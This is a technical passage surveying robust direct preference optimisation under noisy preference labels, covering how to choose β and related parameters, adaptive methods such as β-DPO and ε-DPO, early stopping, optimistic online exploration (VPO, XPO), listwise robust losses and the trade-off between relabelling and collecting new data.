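Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, explain that accuracy on recorded pairs has another weakness, because it gives full credit for correctly ranking two responses that the model would almost never write. They prove that only a form of win rate both respects the annotators' preferences and weights each response by how often the model would produce it.

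It can also count a change that is too small as a success. In the two-response example, suppose the second response really is better and training raises its probability from 10% to 20%. Its implicit reward is now positive and the other's is negative, so the policy counts as ranking the pair correctly, even though it still writes the worse response 80% of the time.

Accuracy rises with quality in some settings but not others. On IMDB reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues found that accuracy on clean pairs correlated strongly with true reward. The fine-tuned starting model had written the responses in those pairs, so they resembled what the policy would produce. On HH, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell as its win rate rose.

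A policy's implicit reward also ranks responses from other sources poorly. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO-trained Llama model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The best dedicated reward model of the same size ranked 70.0% correctly. An outside reward model is therefore likely to be better for comparing parameter settings than the policy's own margins.

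Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between DPO checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, by win rate. The choice then depends partly on the judge's errors. Random errors shrink differences in win rate by the same formula as above, and a judge that favours long answers can reverse them. If the same AI model labelled the training data and judges the results, a policy gets credit for learning that model's biases, so a judge whose faults differ from the annotators' is safer.

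### Ways to choose β, ε and β′

Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 for HH by cross-validation. They measured accuracy on part of the test set, without knowing how many of its labels were wrong. Since the ideal ranking is the same at every ε, any differences in accuracy must have come from limited data or from the course of training.

Using a fixed default avoids the noisy validation labels, but it works well only if one value suits many datasets. The usual default for β is 0.1 in work on HH but 0.01 in much of the work on UltraFeedback. Dr. DPO's default of β′ = 1 doesn't suit every flip rate either, since in the paper's experiments the β′ that gave the best accuracy was lower when more labels were flipped.

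The loss also has to be chosen when the validation labels are wrong. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained Llama-2-7B with several losses and had GPT-5.1 compare each model's answers with those of a DPO model on 800 prompts. The table shows how much more often each model won than lost, in percentage points, at label flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%.

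| Method | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −22, −24, −15 | −21, −21, −9 |
| IPO | −42, −29, −13 | −34, −23, −11 |
| rDPO | +33, +41, +41 | +25, +33, +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44, +52, +37 | +40, +44, +24 |
| Weights learnt from trusted pairs | +41, +52, +53 | +41, +59, +23 |
| Weights learnt without trusted labels | +48, +53, +50 | +45, +61, +24 |

Dr. DPO clearly beat rDPO at flip rates of 20% and 30%, but at 40% the two were too close to tell apart. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate could still rule out cDPO and IPO on this evidence, at least for random flips.

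When the best setting depends on an unknown noise level, one option is to pick the setting that stays close to the best at every noise level tested. In Kim and colleagues' results for DPO-PRO, the smallest of three robustness settings, ρ = 0.008, had the highest reward on clean data but fell 53 points short of the best at the heaviest noise. The largest, ρ = 0.1, was 142 points below the best on clean data. The middle setting, ρ = 0.03, was never more than 18 points below the best of the three. These are single results on one dataset, but the same comparison can be made for any parameter.

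Theory gives formulas for these parameters, but they depend on quantities that the developer doesn't know. Setting χPO's β from its bound requires knowing the coverage of a good policy, and the value of β′ that undoes random flips depends on the true reward gap. In Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, the effect of β also depends on $\alpha_0$, a limit on the scores that the network can give a response. Nobody knows the right limit for a language model, and the β that minimises the bound's leading term is about $0.39/\alpha_0$, which is 0.39 if the limit is 1 and 0.004 if it is 100.

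Estimating the flip rate from the training data would help in choosing ε, but Hölder-DPO's estimator counts pairs of almost equally good responses as errors, so its estimate may be too high. An overestimate harms rDPO more than an underestimate does, so it is safer to set ε below the estimate.

### What a small trusted set can do

Relabelling a random sample gives a more direct estimate. If careful annotators relabel 200 pairs and find that 20% of the recorded labels are wrong, the standard error is 2.8 points and the true rate is probably between 14% and 26%. Several annotators should judge each pair, and the estimate should use only pairs on which they clearly agree, because disagreement on close pairs isn't evidence of a flip. Leaving out the close pairs assumes that flips are as common on them as on clear ones.

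A trusted set can also be used for validation. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, 1,000 trusted pairs are as useful as 6,250 noisy ones, and a developer with a large dataset may already have 6,250 noisy pairs to hold out. Relabelling matters more when the errors have a pattern, because adding more noisy pairs can't correct for it.

Qu and colleagues tested trusted pairs in a third role, as a guide for weighting the training data. Their theory describes the ideal weights. If a share $P$ of clean labels and a share $q$ of noisy labels would favour a response, labels for that response need to have

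$$\frac{P/(1-P)}{q/(1-q)}$$

times the weight of labels against it for DPO to learn the true gap. For a true gap of 1 and 20% of labels flipped, this ratio is 1.5. In practice, they train a small network that sets each pair's weight from the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses. In one version, the network learns weights that lower the DPO loss on trusted pairs.

Another version, PACMR-DPO, needs no trusted labels. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then favours weights that make the policy rank the two responses the same way for both wordings. It uses only pairs on which the policy gives one response at least a 60% chance of being better. In the table, trusted labels led to a better result in only one of six comparisons. Qu and colleagues suggest that, even with correct labels, a small set may not represent the full range of preferences.

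However, they tested only random flips, where trusted labels help least. A policy that favours long answers will favour them for both wordings of a prompt, so PACMR-DPO's check can't detect that bias. Its weights also distinguished flipped pairs from correct ones less well as noise grew. On HH, flipped pairs averaged a weight of 0.39 and correct pairs 0.54 at a 20% flip rate, compared with 0.50 and 0.52 at 40%. The method also has its own parameter to tune. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% cut PACMR-DPO's lead over DPO from 48 points to 34.

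### β-DPO adjusts β for each batch

Adaptive methods change β during training. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the group behind Dr. DPO, first tested whether the best β depends on the data. They compared the original HH pairs with a version in which a small fine-tuned model had written the rejected responses. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher β helped on the altered pairs. They attribute this to the larger quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, but the source of the rejected text also changed, so the gap may not be the only cause.

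β-DPO computes every pair's margin $M_i$ at a baseline $\beta_0$, usually 0.1, and sets

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0.6 and $M_0$ = 1, a batch average of 1.5 gives β = 0.13 and an average of 0.5 gives β = 0.07.

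Before this step, a filter keeps 80% of the batch. It draws pairs with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{-(M_i - M_0)^2/2s^2},$$

where $s$ is a running estimate of the margins' standard deviation. A pair three standard deviations from the average has about 1% of the weight of a pair at the average. The filter therefore tends to drop pairs that strongly contradict the policy, which may be mislabelled, and pairs that the policy already fits very well.

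Wu and colleagues say that a lower β allows bolder updates on close pairs. That is true of the final policy if β stays low throughout training, but a β that changes with every batch acts mainly through the size of each update. The size of a pair's update is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h = m/\beta$ is the change in the log-odds between the two responses and $m$ is the margin. Lowering β shrinks this update whenever the margin is below about 1.28. β-DPO therefore tends to reduce the influence of batches that the policy fits badly, much as Dr. DPO does with individual pairs.

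This can do little about random flips, so any protection against them must come mostly from the filter. In batches of 64 with a 20% flip rate, the share of flipped labels has a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, so most batches contain similar numbers of errors.

The table shows win rates on HH, with GPT-4 comparing the policy's answers with the dataset's chosen ones.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
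|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| With adjusted β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| With filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Setting β separately for each pair by the same formula worked badly, possibly because individual margins vary far more than batch averages. When 40% of the pairs came from the altered data, the win rate was 29% for DPO, 35% for β-DPO and 17% for the per-pair version. With α = 0.6, the formula gives a negative β to any pair whose margin is more than 1.67 below the running average, which would reverse the pair's label unless the code sets a minimum β. The per-pair version also did worse when an outside reward model supplied the margins.

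β-DPO adds parameters that need tuning themselves. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 1, and the best share of pairs to remove was 30% for the larger model and 50% for the smallest. When Wu and colleagues replaced the running average with fixed values from 0 to 10, win rates moved between 53% and 57% without a clear trend. Differences of two or three points in these tests may therefore be due to chance.

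### ε-DPO adjusts β for each pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a per-pair rule that does work. They call it ε-DPO, but their ε is a step size for changing β and has nothing to do with the flip rate. Writing the step size as $s$, the method considers three values for each pair:

$$\beta^- = \frac{\beta}{1+s}, \qquad \beta, \qquad \beta^+ = \frac{\beta}{1-s}.$$

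Without retraining, the method estimates the policy that would result from training at a lower β ($\beta^-$) or a higher one ($\beta^+$). If $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the policy and the reference model give each possible next token, the estimate for $\beta^-$ uses $(1+s)f_\theta - s f_{\text{ref}}$, which amplifies the changes made by training. The estimate for $\beta^+$ uses $(1-s)f_\theta + s f_{\text{ref}}$, which slightly reverses them. A pair uses $\beta^-$ if the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one rise steadily as β falls, and $\beta^+$ if they rise steadily as β rises. Otherwise, it keeps the current β. After each update, the average β across the batch becomes the new β.

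For a small step, this has a simple form. At each token of a response, the policy's next-token probabilities differ from the reference model's by some KL divergence. Let $K_w$ and $K_l$ be the sums of these divergences over the chosen and the rejected response. The method lowers β when

$$h > K_w - K_l$$

and raises it when $h$ is smaller than this difference. Longer responses add up more divergence, so the rule depends on length as well as the margin. The four HH examples that Lee and colleagues print fit this account. The method raised β in the two where the chosen response is longer and lowered it in the two where it is shorter.

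On average, ε-DPO raises β for pairs with low margins, which is the opposite of what β-DPO does. Lee and colleagues argue that this strengthens the signal from pairs that confuse the policy. Like worst-case methods, ε-DPO would also strengthen the signal from pairs that the policy has ranked correctly but whose labels are flipped.

They object that β-DPO would raise β for an HH pair whose chosen response fails to answer the question, because the policy's margin for that pair is 88. But at a margin that large, the pair contributes almost no gradient, so the β either method sets makes little difference.

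At the chosen step size of 0.01, ε-DPO changes the β for any one pair by only about 1%. But these changes accumulate across batches. If ε-DPO lowered β for every pair in 100 successive batches, β would fall from 0.01 to 0.0037. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as an automatic schedule for β, and less as a way of treating pairs differently.

On UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3-8B, ε-DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, ε-DPO scored 36.7% and DPO scored 32.6%. With Mistral-7B, ε-DPO scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 26.8% for DPO.

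Lee and colleagues take their DPO and β-DPO results from other papers, and such baselines vary a lot. The β-DPO paper reports 21.0% for DPO on Mistral-7B and 23.6% for β-DPO, and both are below the DPO result that Lee and colleagues cite. Lee and colleagues also tried 12 combinations of learning rate and step size for each model and describe no separate validation set for choosing between them. Neither adaptive method has results here with flipped labels, so the case for using them on noisy data is still mostly theoretical.

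### Epochs and early stopping

The number of epochs (passes through the data) also controls how closely the policy fits the labels. If random errors flip 20% of otherwise unanimous labels, DPO's average push towards the better response reaches zero at a margin of 1.39. Further training can then raise the policy's agreement with the recorded labels only by learning features of individual pairs, including the flipped ones.

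Training accuracy can reveal whether a policy has fitted flipped labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, a policy that agrees with more than 80% of the recorded labels must have fitted some of the flipped ones. At 95% agreement, it has fitted at least three quarters of them.

The clearest numbers on stopping early come from Chowdhury and colleagues' IMDB test with 40% of labels flipped. DPO had a mean reward of 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.88 after 1,000, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Stopping at step 200 would have avoided nearly half of the reduction in reward caused by noise. SLiC, an older method with a different loss function, fell from 0.94 to 0.90.

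DPO's dip to 0.72 at step 400 came during its first pass through the 10,000 pairs, so repeating the data can't explain it. A developer who saves a model only at the end of each epoch would miss both the early peak and the dip. More passes can still make the model worse, as in the χPO experiments, where DPO's win rate fell over four epochs.

A noisy validation set can reveal a large drop in accuracy. At a 40% flip rate, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 75% appears as a fall in measured accuracy from 58% to 55%, which a few thousand pairs are enough to distinguish from chance. Smaller drops will usually go unnoticed.

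### Tuning the parameters together

Changing one parameter alters the effect of the others. For example, a smaller β also shrinks DPO's updates, so a comparison of β values is fair only if each value has its own learning rate and enough training steps to reach its best result.

β and β′ interact even more directly. Dr. DPO gives a pair with margin $m$ a weight $e^{m/\beta'}$ times that of a pair with margin −$m$. Since $m = \beta h$, the ratio is

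$$e^{\beta h/\beta'}.$$

If $h$ is 10, this ratio is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and β′ = 1. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces it to 1.1, which leaves Dr. DPO close to DPO. Lowering β′ to 0.1 as well restores the ratio to 2.7, but the policy can then get stuck on a wrong ranking more easily. If 80% of many labels favour one response, a margin of only 0.15 for the other is enough for the policy to get stuck. Developers should therefore lower β′ in steps and watch the weights.

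Searching many combinations also makes the best one look better than it is, because its high score will be partly luck. With 800 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points. If 12 combinations were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 2.9 points better than it is, on average. Many reported gains from robust methods are no larger than that.

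### A procedure for a dataset of unknown noise

The steps below combine these results. No experiment has tested the whole procedure.

1. Hold out some prompts with all their pairs, and have several annotators relabel a few hundred of the pairs without seeing the recorded labels. The case for this is statistical. The one direct test of trusted pairs used them for weighting and found little benefit under random flips.

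2. Train a simple classifier to predict the labels from length, formatting and the model that wrote each response. If it does well, don't rely on accuracy on the noisy pairs. Curci and colleagues' experiments support this check, though not any particular cut-off.

3. Train plain DPO for one epoch at several values of β, such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with a separate learning rate for each, and record the KL divergence. Experiments support tuning β and the learning rate together, but the best range depends on the model and data.

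4. Save several checkpoints within the epoch and compare them by win rate on the held-out prompts, using a judge that didn't label the training data. Check a sample of its verdicts by hand. Theory supports win rate over accuracy, while the evidence for stopping within the first epoch comes mainly from one small test.

5. Compare the best DPO model with Dr. DPO and rDPO. For Dr. DPO, start at β′ = 1 and lower it if the weights are nearly equal. For rDPO, set ε at or below the low end of the relabelled estimate. Several experiments with random flips support trying these losses, but the rules for setting β′ and ε rest on calculations.

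6. Flip another 10% to 20% of the training labels and retrain the leading candidates, then prefer a setting that does well both with and without the extra flips. If the original flip rate is ε and the added rate is δ, the total is ε + δ − 2εδ, so adding 20% to an original 20% gives 32%. Nobody has shown that resistance to added random flips predicts resistance to natural errors.

7. Compare the final choice with plain DPO on new prompts that played no part in the selection, and repeat the training with different random seeds if the budget allows. Standard statistics supports this step, whatever the source of the errors. If the lead disappears, use plain DPO.

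## What can new responses and labels add?

Good tuning gets more out of the recorded pairs, but it can't add information they lack. In the earlier four-response example, the data contained neither of the rare responses, A and B, so two reward functions that disagreed about them fit equally well. No offline loss can determine which is right, and relabelling the same pairs wouldn't help. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls this limit the main weakness of offline preference optimisation.

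New labels can break the tie between A and B. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, so the majority of 11 labels is right 95% of the time. If annotators also flip 20% of labels at random, A wins only 64% of comparisons, and the same accuracy takes about 33 labels. But annotators have to be shown A and B together, and the reference model produces each only 5% of the time, so only one in 200 random pairs of its responses contains both.

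### Sampling from the current policy

In online DPO, which Shangmin Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt. An annotator, often another AI model, picks the better one, and training continues on the enlarged dataset.

Labelling new responses sampled from the policy works well for correcting overrated responses. The policy produces these often, so they soon lose comparisons and their learned reward falls. But the policy seldom produces a good response that it underrates, so few labels correct that mistake.

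*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can fail even with two possible responses. For any β below about 0.18, the paper constructs a reference model that gives the better response very little probability. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β falls, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds scores at least 1/8 below the best penalised reward. That period lasts 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 it is fewer than two rounds, so the result matters only for small β, but a policy needs a small β to move far enough to use a response that the reference model hardly ever writes.

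### Caution or optimism from one term

An online learner can instead seek out responses that might turn out to be good. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build this into the reward estimate. Let $J(r,\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy under the reward function $r$, minus the KL penalty, and let $J^*(r)$ be its highest value over all policies. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) chooses the reward function that minimises

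$$-\sum \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\; -\; s\,\alpha\,J^*(r),$$

where α sets the strength of the added term. Online, $s$ is 1, and the term favours reward functions under which a very good policy exists. Offline, $s$ is −1, and it favours reward functions that leave little to gain.

Adding a constant to every reward would raise $J^*$ without changing the fit to the labels. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The closed-form solution from the first section then turns $J^*$ into something that a developer can compute. For the best policy $\pi_r$, the quantity $r - \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response. Its average is therefore the same under any policy, including the calibration policy:

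$$J^*(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Substituting this and dropping the fixed reference model gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPO}} = -\sum\log\sigma(m)\; +\; s\,\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

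This is DPO with a supervised loss when $s = -1$ and the calibration policy is the reference model. When $s = 1$, the same term lowers the probability of the calibration responses and leaves more probability for other responses.

The two-response example, with reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, shows the effect of the sign before any labels are collected. Suppose β is 0.1, the reference model is also the calibration policy, and the reward gap in favour of the second response can be −1, 0 or 1. $J^*$ is then 0.09, 0 and 0.67 respectively. The offline sign selects a gap of 0, so the policy stays at the reference model. The online sign selects a gap of 1, so the policy moves nearly all its probability to the second response.

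If the second response's true reward is lower by 1, enough labels will correct the optimistic estimate. Each comparison adds on average 0.46 more to the optimistic estimate's loss than to that of the true reward function. At α = 10, optimism gives the estimate an initial advantage of 5.8, so it takes about 13 comparisons to cancel that advantage, or 21 if 20% of labels are flipped.

### How XPO samples

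VPO samples both responses from the current policy, which is a problem when β is small. In this example, the optimistic policy would produce two different responses in only one round in 1,200, so getting 13 useful comparisons would take more than 15,000 rounds.

Xie and colleagues' exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) takes one response from the policy and the other from the reference model. The two responses differ in 90% of rounds, so 13 comparisons take about 14 rounds. XPO otherwise uses nearly the same loss as optimistic VPO, with the sampled reference responses in the added term.

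The sampling rule also matters for the guarantees. Cen and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in $d$ fixed features, with parameters no larger than $C$. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall of optimistic VPO is then at most of the order of

$$e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's and the reference model's probabilities. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. But with $C = 1$ the exponential factor is about 160,000 at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.01 it has 45 digits.

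Xie and colleagues' bound has no such factor. It doesn't require linear rewards either, only that the model can represent the best policy and that its implicit rewards stay within a limit $V$. If true rewards span a range of $R$, the best policy found in $T$ rounds falls short by at most about

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

again up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent. The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single distribution could cover all those policies, whether or not the reference model does. With two responses it is at most 2, even if the reference model produces one of them once in a million tries. For a language model it could still be enormous, because a model that can concentrate on any one of $N$ responses has a coefficient of $N$.

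The factor $e^{2R}$ is also large when rewards vary a lot. Chen et al. (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, replace it with a polynomial in the reward range. They report in experiments that their method, SE-POPO, needed fewer samples than earlier methods.

### Why optimism doesn't need convexity

The offline version of VPO also has a guarantee that, with linear rewards, its shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs. The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, but it also contains a term for the policy that training produces. That term can be very large if the pairs hardly vary along some feature.

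The offline guarantee can fail for general reward functions because the practical loss lets the adversary choose before the learner, which is safe only if the set of reward functions is convex. Optimistic training has no adversary and minimises the same quantity over both reward functions and policies, so the order of the two minimisations does not affect the result.

New labels also correct an optimist's mistakes. Let $\hat r$ be the estimate, $r^*$ the truth and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for $\hat r$. If the estimate is optimistic enough that $J^*(\hat r) \ge J^*(r^*)$, the KL penalties cancel and

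$$J^*(r^*) - J(r^*,\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\hat r,\hat\pi) - J(r^*,\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big].$$

The policy can be bad only if the estimate is too high for the responses the policy generates, and the next round collects labels on those same responses. Huang and colleagues, who proved that the policy can fail offline, find the contrast surprising.

The training problem can still be hard. In the two-response example, $J^*$ rises in both directions from a gap of zero. If gradient training starts with the second response slightly underrated, it would push that response's reward down further, even though a gap of 1 gives a much higher $J^*$. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as β shrinks, and exploration also matters most when β is small.

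### Does optimism help in practice?

The evidence so far is modest. Cen and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model to write TL;DR summaries and a larger one to label them. Against online DPO, optimistic VPO won 44.7% of comparisons and lost 41.0% at α = 0.01, and won 45.0% and lost 40.7% at α = 0.1. If there were 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of each lead would be about three points, so either lead could be due to chance. The larger α also made the win rate against the starting model fluctuate more during training.

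In a second test, they trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback prompts, with one round of DPO followed by three rounds of VPO on newly labelled responses. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 14.5 points to 22.5%. New responses, new labels and the added optimism term all contributed to that rise, so the test doesn't show how much of it came from the optimism term alone.

### Offline and online training compared

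The gain from fresh responses is much clearer. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the policy's latest parameters to the model that generates the responses. In offline training they never did, so every response came from the starting model. In online training they copied the parameters after every policy update, and in the semi-online version shown here they did so after every ten updates.

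A program checked the answers to the mathematics problems, and a reward model ranked responses to ordinary user requests. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and scores from two judges on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
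| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |

Offline training achieved more than half of the gain from online training in mathematics, but only a quarter of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 with the GPT-4o judge. Semi-online training performed nearly as well as fully online training, which is useful because the model can write many responses in parallel between updates.

However, the comparison gives online and offline training the same prompts but not the same number of labels. The instruction-following runs used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes. Offline training reuses the same pairs on every pass, while online training collects new ones, so a full online run uses about 47 times as many labelled pairs. The extra labels cost little when a reward model supplies them but a great deal when people do.

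Training on a policy's own responses may help partly because the policy already gives them higher probability, apart from any new information they add. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss is $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability as to the chosen one's. When the rejected response is already rare, training mainly suppresses it, and probability can shift to responses outside the data. In a simulation with four prompts and ten responses, two of them absent from the preference pairs, this shift was smallest when the chosen and rejected responses both started at 12%, as a policy's own responses might, rather than at 2%. The best response then reached a probability of about 60%.

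Developers can also combine recorded pairs with new ones, as in *SIMPLEMIX* (2025). XPO's guarantee holds even with extra pairs from the reference model, so developers can still use the recorded data.

By contrast, offline DPO did better than online DPO in *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages that used the same reward model to label responses for both. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps finding features that the reward model overrates. That is plausible, but online DPO scored so close to the baseline that it may instead have learnt very little.

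### When the new labels are wrong too

Repeated labels remove random errors but not a consistent bias. The table shows how often the majority label is wrong for two annotators. One always knows the better response but flips 20% of labels at random. The other follows the Bradley-Terry model but adds 1 to the reward of the longer response. In this example, the shorter response's true reward is higher by 0.5.

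| Labels per pair | Random flips | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 62% |
| 3 | 10% | 68% |
| 9 | 2% | 78% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | over 99% |

A reward model that gives each response a fixed score is a harder case still, because asking it again returns the same label.

Online training can make a labeller's bias more harmful, because the policy moves towards responses the labeller overrates and then collects more labels on similar ones. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer during training with the reward model, and chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to compensate. Online training on user requests alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, perhaps because the reward model undervalues correct reasoning, or simply because the policy forgot some mathematics.

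Optimism can correct random labelling errors by leading the policy to retry a good response that lost its first comparison, but it doesn't help when the labeller is biased, because that labeller will confirm a wrong guess about which response is better.

### Robust training on ranked lists

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, a different group from the one behind Dr. DPO, make the loss itself allow for wrong labels, both offline and online. An annotator or reward model ranks $K$ responses to each prompt. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. An adversary may replace the recorded ranking with another one with probability ρ:

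$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\ell.$$

The worst ranking is always the reverse of the policy's own, so the method finds it by sorting instead of trying all $K!$ possibilities.

With two responses, the loss equals cDPO's when the policy agrees with the label and plain DPO's when it disagrees. At ρ = 0.1, a pair's gradient weight is 0 at a margin of 2.2 and 0.90 at a margin of −2.2. The method therefore stops the policy from becoming too confident in labels it already fits, but a flipped label that contradicts the policy has as much influence as it does in plain DPO.

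They tested the offline version on UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt. To simulate serious errors, they moved a lower-ranked response to the top of some training lists. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's rankings agreed with clean test rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Lists corrupted | DPO | Listwise, ρ = 0 | Listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Listwise, ρ = 0.1 |
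|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 100% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

At 40% corruption, the robust term adds only 0.008 at its better setting. At ρ = 0.1, it performs worse than having no robust term in every row. Using whole rankings instead of single pairs makes a bigger difference on clean data than the robust term does at 40% corruption.

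In the online test, the policy wrote the responses and a fixed reward model ranked them. GPT-4 preferred Qwen3-8B's answer to the dataset's chosen one in 25.0% of cases after ordinary training on pairs and 23.8% after training on lists of four. Adding the robust term with ρ = 0.05 raised these figures to 27.7% and 28.9%. Longer lists helped only with the robust term, perhaps because the reward model makes more mistakes when ranking four responses. These differences are small, though, and the best ρ for a smaller model was 0.02.

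The online theory is also weaker than XPO's. It shows only that training approaches a policy that small changes wouldn't improve much, and that policy isn't necessarily good.

### Relabelling old pairs or labelling new responses

rDPO's error bound implies that $n$ pairs whose labels are randomly flipped at rate $\varepsilon$ are worth about $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean pairs. For example, 10,000 pairs with 20% of labels flipped are worth about 3,600 clean pairs.

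Suppose a developer can buy another 10,000 labels of the same quality. Spent on new pairs from the same source, they raise the total to 7,200. Spent on second labels for the old pairs, they leave 6,800 pairs on which both labels agree, with 5.9% of those wrong, for a value of about 5,300. The other 3,200 pairs have one label each way and say nothing about which response is better. At any flip rate, the total after relabelling is

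$$\frac{1}{2\,(1-2\varepsilon+2\varepsilon^2)}$$

times the total after adding new pairs. The ratio is 74% at a flip rate of 20% and 96% at 40%, and never exceeds 100%.

Relabelling can be the better option if it targets likely errors. The next table assumes that the developer instead buys 2,000 labels from annotators who make no mistakes.

| Use of 2,000 accurate labels | Total value in clean pairs |
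|---|---|
| Old pairs chosen at random | 4,880 |
| New pairs of the same kind | 5,600 |
| Old pairs of which 38% are flipped | 5,810 |
| Old pairs of which 60% are flipped | 7,120 |

Relabelling existing pairs is better than collecting new ones when more than about 34% of the pairs selected for relabelling have flipped labels. In PLC-DPO's test with 20% random flips, 38% of the pairs it flagged were actually flipped, just above that threshold. With "hard-pair" errors at a 5% flip rate, only 1% of the flagged pairs were flipped, so checking pairs at random would have found more errors.

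These are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume that every pair gives information about the same judgements. Relabelling doesn't help with responses that the data don't cover, however accurate the annotators are.

A small pilot could help a developer choose between relabelling old pairs and collecting new responses. Careful annotators who didn't make the original labels would relabel some old pairs and compare some of the trained policy's responses with the reference model's. Finding many errors in the old labels would be a reason to relabel. If the old labels are mostly right but the policy's responses win far less often than its margins predict, the money is better spent on new responses.
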